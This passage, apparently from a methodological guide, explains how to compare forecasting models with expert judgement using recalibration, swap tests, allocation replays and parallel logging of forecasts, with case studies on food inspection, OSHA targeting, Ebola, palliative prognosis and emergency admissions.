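The analyst beats the model after recalibration, which replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed for it. Before recalibration, the analyst's forecasts are slightly worse than a constant forecast of 35%, and the model seems far better. This analyst is good at telling more dangerous districts from less dangerous ones, but exaggerates the danger in all of them. A correction table or some training might therefore help more than the model would.

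The developer must work out the corrections from earlier forecasts, because fitting them to the cases being scored would build information about the outcomes into the analyst's corrected forecasts. If the aim is to compare the information in the analyst's and the model's forecasts, the developer should correct the model's forecasts in the same way. But if the office will keep using the analyst's uncorrected numbers, the model's added value is still 0.04.

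Recalibration doesn't always change much. In the Canadian intelligence unit that Mandel and Barnes studied, perfect calibration would have lowered the analysts' score only from 0.074 to 0.058.

### Does the expert know something the model does not?

A model can be more accurate than an expert and still lack information that the expert has. The simplest check is to fit a formula that combines both forecasts:

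> log-odds of a crisis = a + b × model's log-odds + c × expert's log-odds

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). If *c* is close to zero, the expert adds nothing to this model. Economists then say the model's forecast "encompasses" the expert's, a term explained in the review *Forecasting* (2020). The developer should check that the combination also does better in rounds not used to fit it. The standard error of *c* has to allow for clusters too.

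A positive *c* doesn't prove that the expert has private information. The expert may simply be making better use of the same rainfall data, in which case a better model could catch up. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that asks whether any model using the same data could do so:

1. Find pairs of cases that look identical in the data available to a model.
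2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two forecasts.
3. Score the expert again with the swapped forecasts.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the swapped forecasts do at least as well as the real ones.

If the expert knows nothing beyond the data, swapping the forecasts makes no difference to accuracy on average. If the real forecasts are more accurate than nearly all the swapped versions, the expert was distinguishing between cases that look the same in the model's data.

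The test was applied to data from 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors had to decide whom to admit to hospital. The Glasgow-Blatchford score estimates the same risk from nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients needing hospital who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
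| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

At either threshold, using the score would have produced more correct decisions than the doctors made, although using the higher threshold would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed care. The doctors still passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have made them less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in two. The other 956 pairs were uninformative because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome.

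The doctors may have asked about blood-thinning drugs, which the score leaves out, so a model with access to medication records might reduce the doctors' advantage. The test also assumes that decisions do not affect outcomes. In this study, patients were counted as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure in hospital, but patients who were sent home could not have one during that visit. Alur and colleagues argue that counting readmissions within 30 days largely solves this problem.

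Extra information does not guarantee much better forecasts. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted the same patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not usefully divide further. Adding the doctors' decisions lowered the squared error from 0.144 to 0.136 on 724 held-out patients, a difference they did not consider significant. However, they give a separate confidence interval for each figure, and a paired test might have been more sensitive.

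*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the swap test to college advisers at Georgia State University. Five of the 20 kinds of help that advisers gave were linked to students' later results in ways that the administrative data could not explain. But the links may reflect the effect of the help rather than the advisers' knowledge. Students who ask for a course schedule are also likely to return next term anyway. The test is weak for very rare outcomes, such as famines, and for very common ones, because few swaps then change the score. Schechtman and colleagues matched students only within the same semester, and a famine office should likewise match districts within the same round.

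Experts may add information only in some cases. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, compared radiologists with eight algorithms that looked for collapsed lung tissue in 500 chest X-rays, and found that they performed about equally well overall. In 148 of the X-rays, every algorithm reported a collapse, and the radiologists' answers still correlated with the truth. The published rates imply that one radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 patients without a collapse but missed 17 of the 106 who had one. The radiologist was therefore right in 107 cases and the algorithms in 106, so whether the radiologist's information is useful depends on how harmful a missed collapse is compared with a false alarm.

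Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, studied this dependence in 25 combinations of five radiologists and five conditions. The radiologists' readings improved the model's predictions considerably. When a false alarm and a miss were equally bad, the readings changed the best decision for some patients in all 25 combinations. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, they did so in only seven, because treatment then required a probability above 83% and the readings rarely moved a patient's probability across that threshold. Both X-ray studies used the majority opinion of other radiologists as the truth, so some of what the radiologists added may have been knowledge of how their colleagues read X-rays.

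## Replaying allocation decisions to see what better forecasts are worth

The radiologists' readings often improved a model's probabilities without changing anyone's treatment, and the same can happen with any forecast. For example, the aid agency sends food whenever it puts the risk of a crisis above 25%. Raising its estimate for a district from 40% to 90% improves the Brier score if the crisis comes, but the agency would have sent food anyway. A forecast adds value only where it changes a decision, so measuring a model's value means looking at decisions as well as errors.

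### Aid for three districts out of six

Suppose the agency can send convoys to three of six districts, and each convoy carries enough food for everyone in need in its district. The agency's expert and two models each forecast how many people in each district will need food. Under each set of forecasts, the agency would send the convoys to the three districts with the highest numbers, shown in bold. All figures are in thousands of people.

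| District | Actual need | Expert | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | **65** | **60** | **88** |
| B | 60 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 35 | **55** | 40 |
| D | 30 | **60** | **50** | **45** |
| E | 20 | **50** | 40 | **45** |
| F | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Average error | | 25 | 20 | 12 |
| People reached | | 140 | 170 | 140 |

Using the first model's forecasts would have reached 30,000 more people than using the expert's, and the whole gain comes from sending a convoy to C instead of E. For comparison, the best possible choice would have reached 200,000 people, and drawing three districts at random would have reached 130,000 on average.

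> share of possible gain = (people reached − chance) / (best possible − chance)

The expert captured 10/70, or 14%, of the possible gain over chance, and the model would have captured 40/70, or 57%.

The second model's forecasts are closer to the truth than the expert's in every district, and their average error is less than half as large. But both sets of forecasts lead to the same three districts, so the model adds no value for this decision. It could still be useful for another decision, such as how much food to load on each truck.

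One season is weak evidence about any of them. There are 20 ways to choose three districts out of six, and nine of those choices reach at least 140,000 people, so a random draw would do at least as well as the expert nearly half the time. It would match the first model one time in five. The agency needs many seasons, and should test the difference in people reached in the same way as a difference in Brier scores.

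### How to replay a past allocation

A replay repeats this comparison on the agency's own records.

1. Find the allocation as the agency made it, and the date on which it became final.
2. Write down the budget and every constraint on that date, such as closed roads or promised minimum shipments.
3. Run the model on the information that existed by then.
4. Turn its forecasts into an allocation under the same budget and constraints, using a rule chosen before looking at the outcomes.
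5. Find out how much each district turned out to need, including the districts that received nothing.
6. Calculate how much of that need each allocation would have met.
7. Do the same for every allocation in the period, including the uneventful ones.

Leaving a constraint out of the replay gives the model options that the expert never had. If floods had closed the road to C, the first model's next-highest forecast, E, would have replaced C in its selection. The model and the expert would then have chosen the same districts, and the model would have had no lead.

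Step 5 is difficult where earlier decisions hid or changed the need. A replay also assumes that staff would carry out the model's allocation. Checking this requires a trial, such as the one of medicines in Sierra Leone.

### When there is no fixed budget

Weather forecasters use the cost-loss model to value their forecasts for decisions that are a separate yes or no for each case. The model applies the aid agency's rule of acting when the probability of the event exceeds *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of acting and *L* is the avoidable loss.

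> value = (expense without forecasts − expense with forecasts) / (expense without forecasts − expense with perfect forecasts)

If the event happens in a share *s* of cases, the average expenses per case are:

> without forecasts: the smaller of C (always act) and s × L (never act)
>
> with forecasts: C × share of cases acted on + L × share of cases missed
>
> with perfect forecasts: s × C

For the agency, *C* is $1 million and *L* is $4 million, as before. Suppose 20 of 100 districts have a crisis. Never acting costs $80 million and always acting costs $100 million, so the expense without forecasts is $80 million. Perfect forecasts would reduce it to $20 million.

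| | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Districts that get food | 30 | 25 |
| Crises among them | 14 | 15 |
| Crises missed | 6 | 5 |
| Total expense | $54 million | $45 million |
| Value | 43% | 58% |
| Net benefit | 0.087 | 0.117 |

The last row is the equivalent measure in medicine. It needs only the threshold *t*, which here is C/L:

> net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

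With a threshold of 25%, each false alarm cancels a third of the benefit of catching a crisis. The model's lead of 0.03 in net benefit equals catching three more crises per 100 districts with no extra false alarms. Each crisis caught saves a net $3 million, so the lead is worth $9 million, which matches the difference in total expense. Doctors often find net benefit easier to use because they can say how many healthy people they would treat to catch one sick person without putting a price on either.

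Both measures depend on who uses the forecast. If a missed crisis cost $20 million instead of $4 million, following the expert's warnings would cost $150 million and following the model's would cost $125 million. Sending food everywhere would cost only $100 million, so the agency would do better to ignore both sets of warnings. Probabilities would be more useful to it than yes-or-no warnings, because it could send food wherever the risk was above 5%. A developer should therefore calculate the forecast's value at every threshold a user might reasonably have.

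### Chicago's restaurant inspections

The Chicago Department of Public Health inspects more than 15,000 restaurants and other food businesses without warning. In 2015 it introduced a model that estimates which ones are likely to have a critical violation, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature, so that inspectors can visit those first. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) examines the model and the replay the city used to test it.

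The replay reordered 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014 by predicted risk, keeping the number of visits per day constant. Both orders included the same businesses, so the outcomes were known for all of them and only the timing changed. Under the model's order, inspectors would have reached businesses with critical violations an average of 7.4 days earlier than they did. The standard deviation of this change was 25 days. If the changes followed a bell curve, inspectors would have reached nearly four in ten of these businesses later than they did.

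The baseline for the 7.4 days is the order in which inspectors actually made their visits. That order was the department's routine and may not have been intended as a ranking of risk, so the replay doesn't show that the model beats an expert's forecast. The city also reported that the first half of the model's visits included 69% of the businesses with critical violations. The first half of a random order would include 50% on average, so comparing 69% with 50% tests the model against chance, not the department's routine.

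Kannan and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the size of the gain. The strongest predictor in the model was which group of inspectors had made the previous visit. One group had found critical violations in 41% of its inspections and another in 2%. The model scheduled all 99 businesses last seen by the first group among the first 234 visits, and inspectors cited 43 of them. Those businesses may have been dirtier, or the first group may be stricter. If strict inspectors tend to return to the same places, the model is better at predicting citations than danger.

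The replay also assumes that a restaurant cited in late October would have been cited in early September. But some violations come and go, and two temperature-related ones were more common in the summer.

After 2015, inspectors found several kinds of critical violation more often on routine visits, as one might expect if they were arriving earlier. But if they were, they should have found fewer problems on inspections prompted by complaints, and they found more. Stricter inspectors or a changing mix of restaurants could explain both increases, so these results don't show whether the model got inspectors to violations earlier. Nobody knows when inspectors would have visited each restaurant without the model, so the department can no longer measure directly how much time it saves.

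A second Chicago system shows why a comparison has to give both methods the same inspection budget. It used the searches and locations of Google users to flag restaurants that might be making people ill. Inspectors found violations at 52% of the flagged restaurants they visited, compared with 23% on routine visits. But the system led to only 132 inspections, while the department made 9,495 routine ones in the same months. Any method that picks only the most suspicious cases should have a higher success rate than one that has to cover them all.

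### Workplace inspections in the United States

Finding violations sooner does not necessarily prevent harm. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated how many serious injuries workplace inspections prevented in the United States. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to list the workplaces that had the highest injury rates two years earlier. Many local offices could not visit every workplace on their list, so software chose some at random. The study compared the chosen workplaces with the others and found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

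They then estimated how many injuries the same number of inspections would have prevented if OSHA had chosen workplaces differently. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results.

| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, as a multiple of the actual programme |
|---|---|
| High injury rate two years earlier, then a lottery (actual programme) | 1.0 |
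| Most injuries over the past four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
| Largest effect of an inspection predicted by machine learning | 2.2 |

The baseline here applies a fixed rule and then selects at random. It doesn't use inspectors' judgement, so the study doesn't show whether the models would beat an experienced inspector.

Most of the gain does not require machine learning. Averaging past injuries over four years provides three-quarters of what the best model adds to the actual programme (0.9 of 1.2). Conversable Economist points out that a single year's injury rate is erratic, so one bad accident can put a fairly safe workplace on the list, and suggests that regulators might prefer a simple rule they can explain. The change of target may also matter, since OSHA's list used injuries per 100 workers, whereas the model predicted the number of injuries.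 Using the number favours large workplaces, where one visit can protect more people.

Johnson and colleagues made two checks that any replay could use. First, they trained the models on the lists from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to the lists from 2007 to 2010, so that the models used only data OSHA would have had. The benefits were similar. Second, they looked for changes at workplaces that were not inspected, since a new rule could make some employers more careful and others less. Workplaces just above the cut-off for the list were much more likely to be inspected than those just below it, but among uninspected workplaces, injuries were about the same on both sides. However, employers did not learn that they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and they might react more to a rule they could predict.

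The replay also depends on inspections preventing injuries. In the full sample of 16,141 cases, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by about 3.5%, with a standard error of 1.7 points, which is only just significant. This is smaller than the 9% effect of an actual inspection because some selected workplaces were never inspected and some unselected ones were. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) found no significant effects, but its randomised trial had only 2,520 worksites. Other things being equal, the trial's standard error would be about two and a half times as large, so it could easily have missed an effect of 3.5%. The two findings are compatible, but the size of the effect to which the table's multiples apply is uncertain.

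OSHA updated the programme in May 2025, as ISHN's *OSHA Updates Inspection Program For Workplaces With Highest Injury, Illness Rates* (2025) reports. The new criteria still rely on injury rates, but Safety+Health's *OSHA revises Site-Specific Targeting program* says they also cover workplaces whose rates rose between 2021 and 2023.

### Better forecasts or more capacity

In the example with six districts, a fourth convoy would go to C, which has the expert's next-highest forecast. The expert would then reach 190,000 people instead of 140,000. This gain of 50,000 is larger than the 30,000 gained by keeping three convoys and using the first model. With four convoys, the first model's forecasts would lead to the same choice of districts as the expert's, so the model would add nothing.

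Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, introduced a measure for this choice:

> prediction-access ratio = gain from serving more people / gain from predicting better

Here the ratio is 50/30, or about 1.7, so the convoy is the better purchase if it costs less than 1.7 times as much as the model. In the simplest case that Perdomo analyses, the benefits of help follow a bell curve. The ratio for small improvements is then the square root of the share of variation the forecast explains, divided by the share of people the programme can serve. If a forecast explains 4% of the variation and the programme serves 2% of people, the ratio is 0.2/0.02, or 10. When places are very scarce, even a poor forecast can fill them with people who would benefit, so adding places helps more than improving the forecast.

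Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, extended the argument to programmes that look for the people in greatest need. They tested it on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers, using a model that predicted how long each would be out of work. The model explained 15% of the variation in that time, which is typical of such models. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. An office that screened the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would find 28% of these long spells. It would find 56% by screening 25% of jobseekers, and would have to screen about 40% to find three quarters.

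In their mathematical model, a small increase in capacity often finds at least as many people as an equal increase in the share of variation explained. This holds, for example, when the forecast explains between 15% and 85% of the variation, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the programme cannot screen more people than the group contains. Improving the forecast finds more people when the current forecast explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and there are just enough places for everyone in need.

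"Equal" here means equal in percentage points, which can be misleading because going from 15% to 25% of jobseekers means screening two thirds more people, and that may cost far more than improving a model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues leave each agency to supply its own costs. They show that if improving prediction costs a quarter as much per point as expanding screening, it becomes the better investment in many more cases, though very small programmes should still expand first. A simpler model can also leave more money for places. In the German data, a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper delivered 1% to 8% less value than the complex model.

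The argument assumes that the agency already has a forecast of moderate quality. If the caseworkers' present choices are barely better than chance, a first model may be worth more than extra places, and the agency has to measure how good those choices are to find out. The argument also doesn't help where capacity can't grow, as with the health officer's 600 courses of antibiotic. Perdomo limits the argument to interventions that rarely do harm, which excludes invasive medical tests, for example.

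Better prediction may add little in Wisconsin's schools. In 2012, the state introduced a system that estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found that it ranked students well. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, against fewer than 70% of those it labelled high-risk. Its effect on graduation is less clear. Students who just received the high-risk label were about 5 percentage points more likely to graduate than similar students who just missed it, with a 95% confidence interval of −2 to 12 points.

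Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models, one on all the data and one only on facts about each student's school and district. Each model flagged the 11% of students it ranked most at risk. Of the students flagged by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those flagged by the simpler one. If help raises each flagged student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, both models lead to the same number of extra graduates. They conclude that the main obstacle is finding help that works, since identifying the students who need it is fairly easy.

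This depends on how the help works. If it is effective for a fixed share of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time, the full model does better because its group contains 39 such students per 100, compared with 32 in the simpler model's group. The study did not test what more counsellors would achieve, and it compared the models with each other, not with teachers' judgement of who was struggling. A comparison with teachers' judgement would be hard to make now because, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what help students received in response to the scores. A replay would therefore have no record of how schools allocated help.

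## Recording expert forecasts next to a model before it is used

An organisation that hasn't started using its model can avoid most of this reconstruction by recording its experts' forecasts from now on. In parallel recording, an expert logs a forecast for each live case before seeing the model's, and a computer timestamps both. The model doesn't affect any decisions during the test, so the health officer still loads the truck as she sees fit. At the end of the quarter, someone scores both sets of forecasts against what happened. The model's forecasts are best hidden from the expert until the whole test is over, because seeing them in one round could change her forecasts in the next.

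Some hospitals already test models in silent trials, which *AI as an intervention* (2025) describes as running a model in the background without influencing clinical decisions. These trials measure the model's accuracy, and *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) points out that they also test whether its inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or too many alerts would make it impractical. But they don't measure what the model adds to doctors' judgement unless the hospital also records what the doctors expect. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review that found inconsistent terms and no formal guidance for silent evaluation in healthcare.

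### What to put in the log

For the health officer, a minimal entry might look like this.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and deadline | How many patients at the border clinic will need the antibiotic between 1 April and 30 June? |
| Expert's forecast | 130, and 80% sure of between 90 and 180 |
| Main reason | The nurse reports more fevers than usual |
| Who made it, and when | Health officer, 27 March, 10:15 |
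| What she had seen | Stock count from the town clinic; no model |
| Model's forecast | 145, and 80% sure of between 110 and 190; version 2.1, data up to 27 March |
| Decision | 100 courses, sent on 29 March |
| Outcome | 150, from the clinic's register |

The officer forecasts the clinic's need rather than shortages, because the officer's own shipment affects whether the clinic runs out. Nobody should be able to edit an entry, so a revised forecast goes on a new line. If the officer gives no forecast, the log should record that and the reason.

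Collecting enough cases can take a long time. *The silent trial* (2022) advises choosing a clinical team that sees enough patients to finish within a reasonable period. The health officer makes only 12 forecasts a year, one for each of three clinics every quarter, so a ministry would have to include many districts.

### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

The Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020 in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo caused more than 3,300 reported cases and 2,100 deaths. Towards its end, researchers recorded forecasts from 15 experts, most of them from the World Health Organization and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. The experts forecast cases from November 2019 to March 2020 in 40 interviews, about half of them with people who were in the outbreak area or had just left it.

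For each health zone, an expert placed 20 chips over ranges of possible case counts for the coming month, such as 0–1 or 2–4. Each chip stood for a probability of 5%, so eight chips on 0–1 meant a 40% chance of at most one case and a 60% chance of two or more. Two models forecast cases in the same zones from the previous 60 days of cases. One model assumed that infection could spread between any two zones, though less easily over longer distances, and the other that it could spread only between neighbouring zones.

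The models and the experts' combined forecast had about the same overall Brier score, and no single expert consistently outperformed the models. But the experts overstated the risk of small flare-ups. For February, they put the chance of at least two cases above 50% in eight of eleven zones, and only one of these, Beni, reported any cases. They also tended to underestimate the risk of large outbreaks. They gave Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases in January, when it had 22.

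The models tended to rank the zones slightly better, which could matter more than the Brier score to a team deciding where to send vaccinators. For January, the models put Beni above Mandima at the middle thresholds, whereas almost all the experts expected cases in Mandima, which had none. The experts did better in March, when no zone reported a case. They may have realised that the outbreak was ending, while the models were still extrapolating from earlier cases.

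The comparison did not fully follow the design. Some interviews took place two weeks before the month began, but the models used data up to the day before it began, which gave the models an advantage. The models' results were also on a public website, so some experts may have seen them.

The forecasts were meant partly to find sites for a vaccine trial in zones the outbreak had not yet reached. The experts could therefore name further zones at risk, and the researchers counted any zone an expert did not name as a forecast of 0%. On zones outside the main survey, the experts' combined forecast beat both models every month. However, none of these zones reached two cases from January to March, so always forecasting 0% would have earned a perfect score in those months. The result is therefore weak evidence that experts can tell where Ebola will spread next.

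### What a tie means for adoption

Patients in palliative care and their families often ask how long the patient has left. *The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)* (Stone, Kalpakidou and colleagues, 2021) compared clinicians' estimates with a formula's predictions for 1,833 people with incurable cancer in England and Wales. A doctor and a nurse each estimated whether the patient would live for days (under two weeks), weeks, or months (eight weeks or more). If they disagreed, they discussed the case and settled on one answer. The formula, PiPS-B, predicted one of the same three categories from the patient's symptoms, general condition and a blood test. The results below are for the 1,484 patients with complete data.

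| | Clinicians right | Clinicians wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PiPS-B right | 685 | 225 |
| PiPS-B wrong | 229 | 345 |

The formula and the experts were each right for 61% of patients. Always answering "months" would have been right for just under half. The difference between the formula and the experts was not significant, but the study was large enough to make a large advantage for either unlikely. Calculated from the counts in the table, the 95% confidence interval for the formula's lead runs from about −3 to +3 percentage points.

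A tie means replacing the clinicians' estimate with the formula would not improve accuracy, so the choice depends on cost and convenience. The formula requires a blood test, and one family doctor questioned whether it was ethical to take blood from dying patients at home. A version without the blood test, PiPS-A, was right for 56% of patients, compared with 62% for the clinicians. The formula still takes some of a clinician's time, because one of its inputs is a clinician's rating of the patient's overall health.

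Also, in 454 cases exactly one of the two methods was right, so a doctor who always knew which to believe would have been right for 77% of patients. Nobody has shown how to tell which one is right, but the possible gain is a reason to study the two together before rejecting the formula.

The result might be different elsewhere. These doctors had a median of nine years' experience and the nurses 19, and Stone and colleagues suggest that the formula could be more useful where staff are less experienced or have nobody to give a second opinion. A hospital that wants the formula for junior doctors should record junior doctors' estimates. Some clinicians said they would use the formula to support them in difficult conversations even if it were no more accurate, but accuracy scores can't show whether it would help with those.

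*The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022) separately scored the probabilities of survival that clinicians also gave. For survival to 30 days, the doctors' Brier score was 0.169. The article reports an "index of predictive accuracy" of 0.72, supposedly measured against a forecaster who knows only the overall survival rate. But 60.3% of patients survived that long, so such a forecaster would have a Brier score of 0.239, which would make the doctors' index about 0.29. The published figure fits a much weaker baseline, a forecaster who gives every patient no chance of surviving.

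### Forecasts from nurses on duty

An emergency department could prepare beds earlier if it knew on arrival which patients would be admitted to the hospital. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked nurses at six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York to predict, yes or no, whether each patient would be admitted. The nurses answered at the end of triage, the first assessment of each patient. Over two months, 574 nurses recorded predictions for 46,912 of 53,755 visits. The machine learning model was correct for 85.4% of these visits and the nurses for 81.6%. The published rates imply the following results per 1,000 visits.

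| | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted admissions | 127 | 139 |
| Predicted admissions that did not happen | 115 | 89 |
| Missed admissions | 69 | 57 |

The model made fewer false predictions of admission than the nurses and missed fewer admissions, so it was better however a hospital weighs an empty bed against a patient waiting for one. About 20% of patients needed admission, so always predicting that a patient would not be admitted would have been right about 80% of the time. On accuracy alone, the nurses did only slightly better than that.

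Adding the nurses' answers to the model's did not improve accuracy, which was 86.7% without them and 86.2% with them at the threshold used for this test. But this was a crude way to check whether the nurses knew anything useful that the model did not capture, because the combination predicted admission only if more than half of the votes were for it. If the model and the nurse had one vote each, the nurse could cancel an admission the model had predicted but could never add one it had missed. The model also used the nurses' severity scores and notes, so it already contained some of their judgement. The swap test for expert-only information would have been a better check.

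Nover and colleagues did not test the model in real time, so only the nurses made their forecasts under live working conditions. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* (2025) describes putting the model into the daily workflow as the next phase.

People may forecast differently when they know researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect). *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong, Kanter-Eivin and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid this by using predictions that nurses at an Ontario hospital had entered as part of their ordinary work. The hospital had added a question about whether the patient would be admitted to its triage screen, so that services such as discharge planning could see likely admissions early. Nurses answered it for 134,891 of 162,392 visits between March 2019 and July 2024.

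These nurses were right 85.8% of the time, more often than those in New York, but they correctly predicted only 37% of admissions, compared with 65% in New York. Their accuracy was higher mainly because fewer patients needed admission. Predicting that nobody would be admitted would have been right 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than the nurses. The nurses' predictions were still informative, because 48% of the patients they flagged needed admission, compared with 14% of all patients.

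The Ontario nurses correctly predicted 53% of admissions in April 2019, soon after the question was introduced, but later as few as 28%. Armstrong and colleagues see the early peak as suggestive evidence of a Hawthorne effect, because the system was new and managers were telling nurses to make predictions. If the New York nurses were also trying harder than usual, the model's lead over their ordinary guesses would be more than 3.8 points. The gap between the two groups of nurses doesn't measure this effect, because the hospitals had different patients and counted admissions differently. For example, the Ontario figures include patients who returned within 30 days and needed admission.

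Routine records have the opposite problem. The Ontario nurses' answers had no immediate effect on care in the emergency department, and nobody rewarded accuracy or gave them feedback. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses may therefore have answered less carefully. The nurses may also have skipped the cases they were least sure about.

### Who takes part

The emergency department studies cover most of the nurses on duty, but many comparisons depend on volunteers. In November 2024, Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues (*Beyond Traditional Surveillance*, 2025) asked people at a US forecasting workshop about the coming influenza season in Pennsylvania. The 114 who responded were public health officials, epidemiologists and disease modellers from across the country, so most were not forecasting for their own state. They had five minutes per question. The study compared their forecasts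 with those of a model, a smoothed curve fitted to figures from a few past seasons.

One question was about the peak number of hospitalisations. The actual peak was 4,318, more than three times the peak of any of the previous three seasons, so the correct option was the highest one, "1,401 or more". The model gave that option a probability of 7%, and only about 5% of the experts chose it. The experts were more sensible about a peak of 200 or fewer, which only 3% of them chose, while the model gave it a probability of 21%.

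The other question asked for the probability that H3, a type of influenza that often causes more severe symptoms, would be dominant. Hoyt and colleagues report that the experts did better here, but their comparison treated each probability as a forecast of H3's share of cases. Someone certain that H3 would cause 60% of cases should have answered 100%, because H3 would then be dominant. H3's share turned out to be 40%, and the experts got credit for answers of 40%, which meant a 40% chance that H3 would be dominant. The result therefore doesn't show that the experts forecast better than the model.

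*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a proper parallel recording of human and model forecasts. For 21 weeks from October 2020, volunteers forecast national cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. They had to submit by Tuesday noon, using only information available by Monday night. For cases two weeks ahead, the error of their combined forecasts was 11% smaller than that of an ensemble of other teams' models, but for deaths it was 26% larger. The error measure penalises both wide forecast ranges and outcomes that fall outside them. The volunteers adapted faster than the models when cases in Germany stopped rising in November, possibly because they knew about a new partial lockdown. Models may have an advantage with deaths because deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay.

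The volunteers were also overconfident. When they forecast two weeks ahead, the ranges they were 90% sure of contained the actual number of cases only 55% of the time. It is hard to say whom they represent. Most of the 32 participants forecast only once, and the only two who took part every week were co-authors of the study. Most participants were based in Britain and may not have known the situation in Germany or Poland well.

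A follow-up study, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024), offered prizes and weekly feedback. Ninety people took part over 13 weeks in 2021, but most again forecast only once, and the researchers themselves made 22% of the forecasts. Which forecasts did best depended on how the researchers measured error.

| Forecasts two weeks ahead | Human error compared with the models', in absolute numbers | The same, on a logarithmic scale |
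|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5% larger | 9% smaller |
| Deaths | 6% larger | 3% smaller |

Absolute errors give most weight to the weeks with the highest numbers, while a logarithmic scale treats being wrong by a factor of two as equally bad at any level. Either can be reasonable, but the developer should choose before seeing the results. A hospital short of beds, for example, may care about the absolute number of patients. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports a study that was registered in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable measure afterwards.

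Human and model forecasts were not fully separate in the UK study. Participants could consult any model they liked, and the ensemble they competed against included their own combined forecast. The earlier study had removed the volunteers' forecasts from the ensemble before comparing the two. In *Navigating Uncertainty*, Bosse (2024) concludes that people and models performed about equally well in both studies, but urges caution because the samples were small and the results were sensitive to how the forecasts were evaluated.

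A ministry deciding whether to replace its epidemiologists' judgement with a model should collect forecasts during working hours from everyone who normally makes them, and report how many stop answering. It learns little from people who forecast once out of curiosity.

### Does the logged number drive the decision?

Even the right people may give researchers a different number from the one they act on. Palliative care clinicians told Stone and colleagues that they were often deliberately vague with patients, and one consultant never used numbers. A trainee doctor thought some doctors overestimate survival partly to avoid upsetting people. An estimate on a research form may therefore be more realistic than what the family hears and plans around.

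The Ebola experts' high probabilities for small flare-ups might have a similar explanation. Someone who wants to keep a response team in a zone may say 60% when they believe 30%, because withdrawing too early would be worse than staying too long. The interviews can't show whether the experts did this or honestly overestimated the risk.

Logging the officer's decisions next to her forecasts helps the developer check whether the forecasts reflect the expectations behind her shipments. They probably do if she sends more antibiotic to the clinics where she has logged higher need, allowing for stock and promised minimums. If the shipments and forecasts are unrelated, she may have made up some of the forecasts for the researchers. The developer should then ask her how she decides, and give more weight to what her past shipments imply.

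Recording forecasts can also improve the forecasting it is meant to measure. Writing down a number may make the officer call the border clinic first, and seeing her past errors may show her that her forecasts for the valley are always too low. Suppose her forecasts would have a Brier score of 0.20 without a log but score 0.17 with one, and the model scores 0.16. Compared with her logged forecasts, the model is only 0.01 better, although it is 0.04 better than her forecasts would have been without the log. The log alone provides 0.03 of that 0.04, probably at a lower cost.

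Writing forecasts down may not be enough to improve them. The Ontario nurses made predictions for more than five years without getting noticeably better, and nobody told them how their earlier ones had turned out. A ministry that wants its officers to improve should send them their scores, but if it wants to measure current practice, it should wait until the test is over before sending them.

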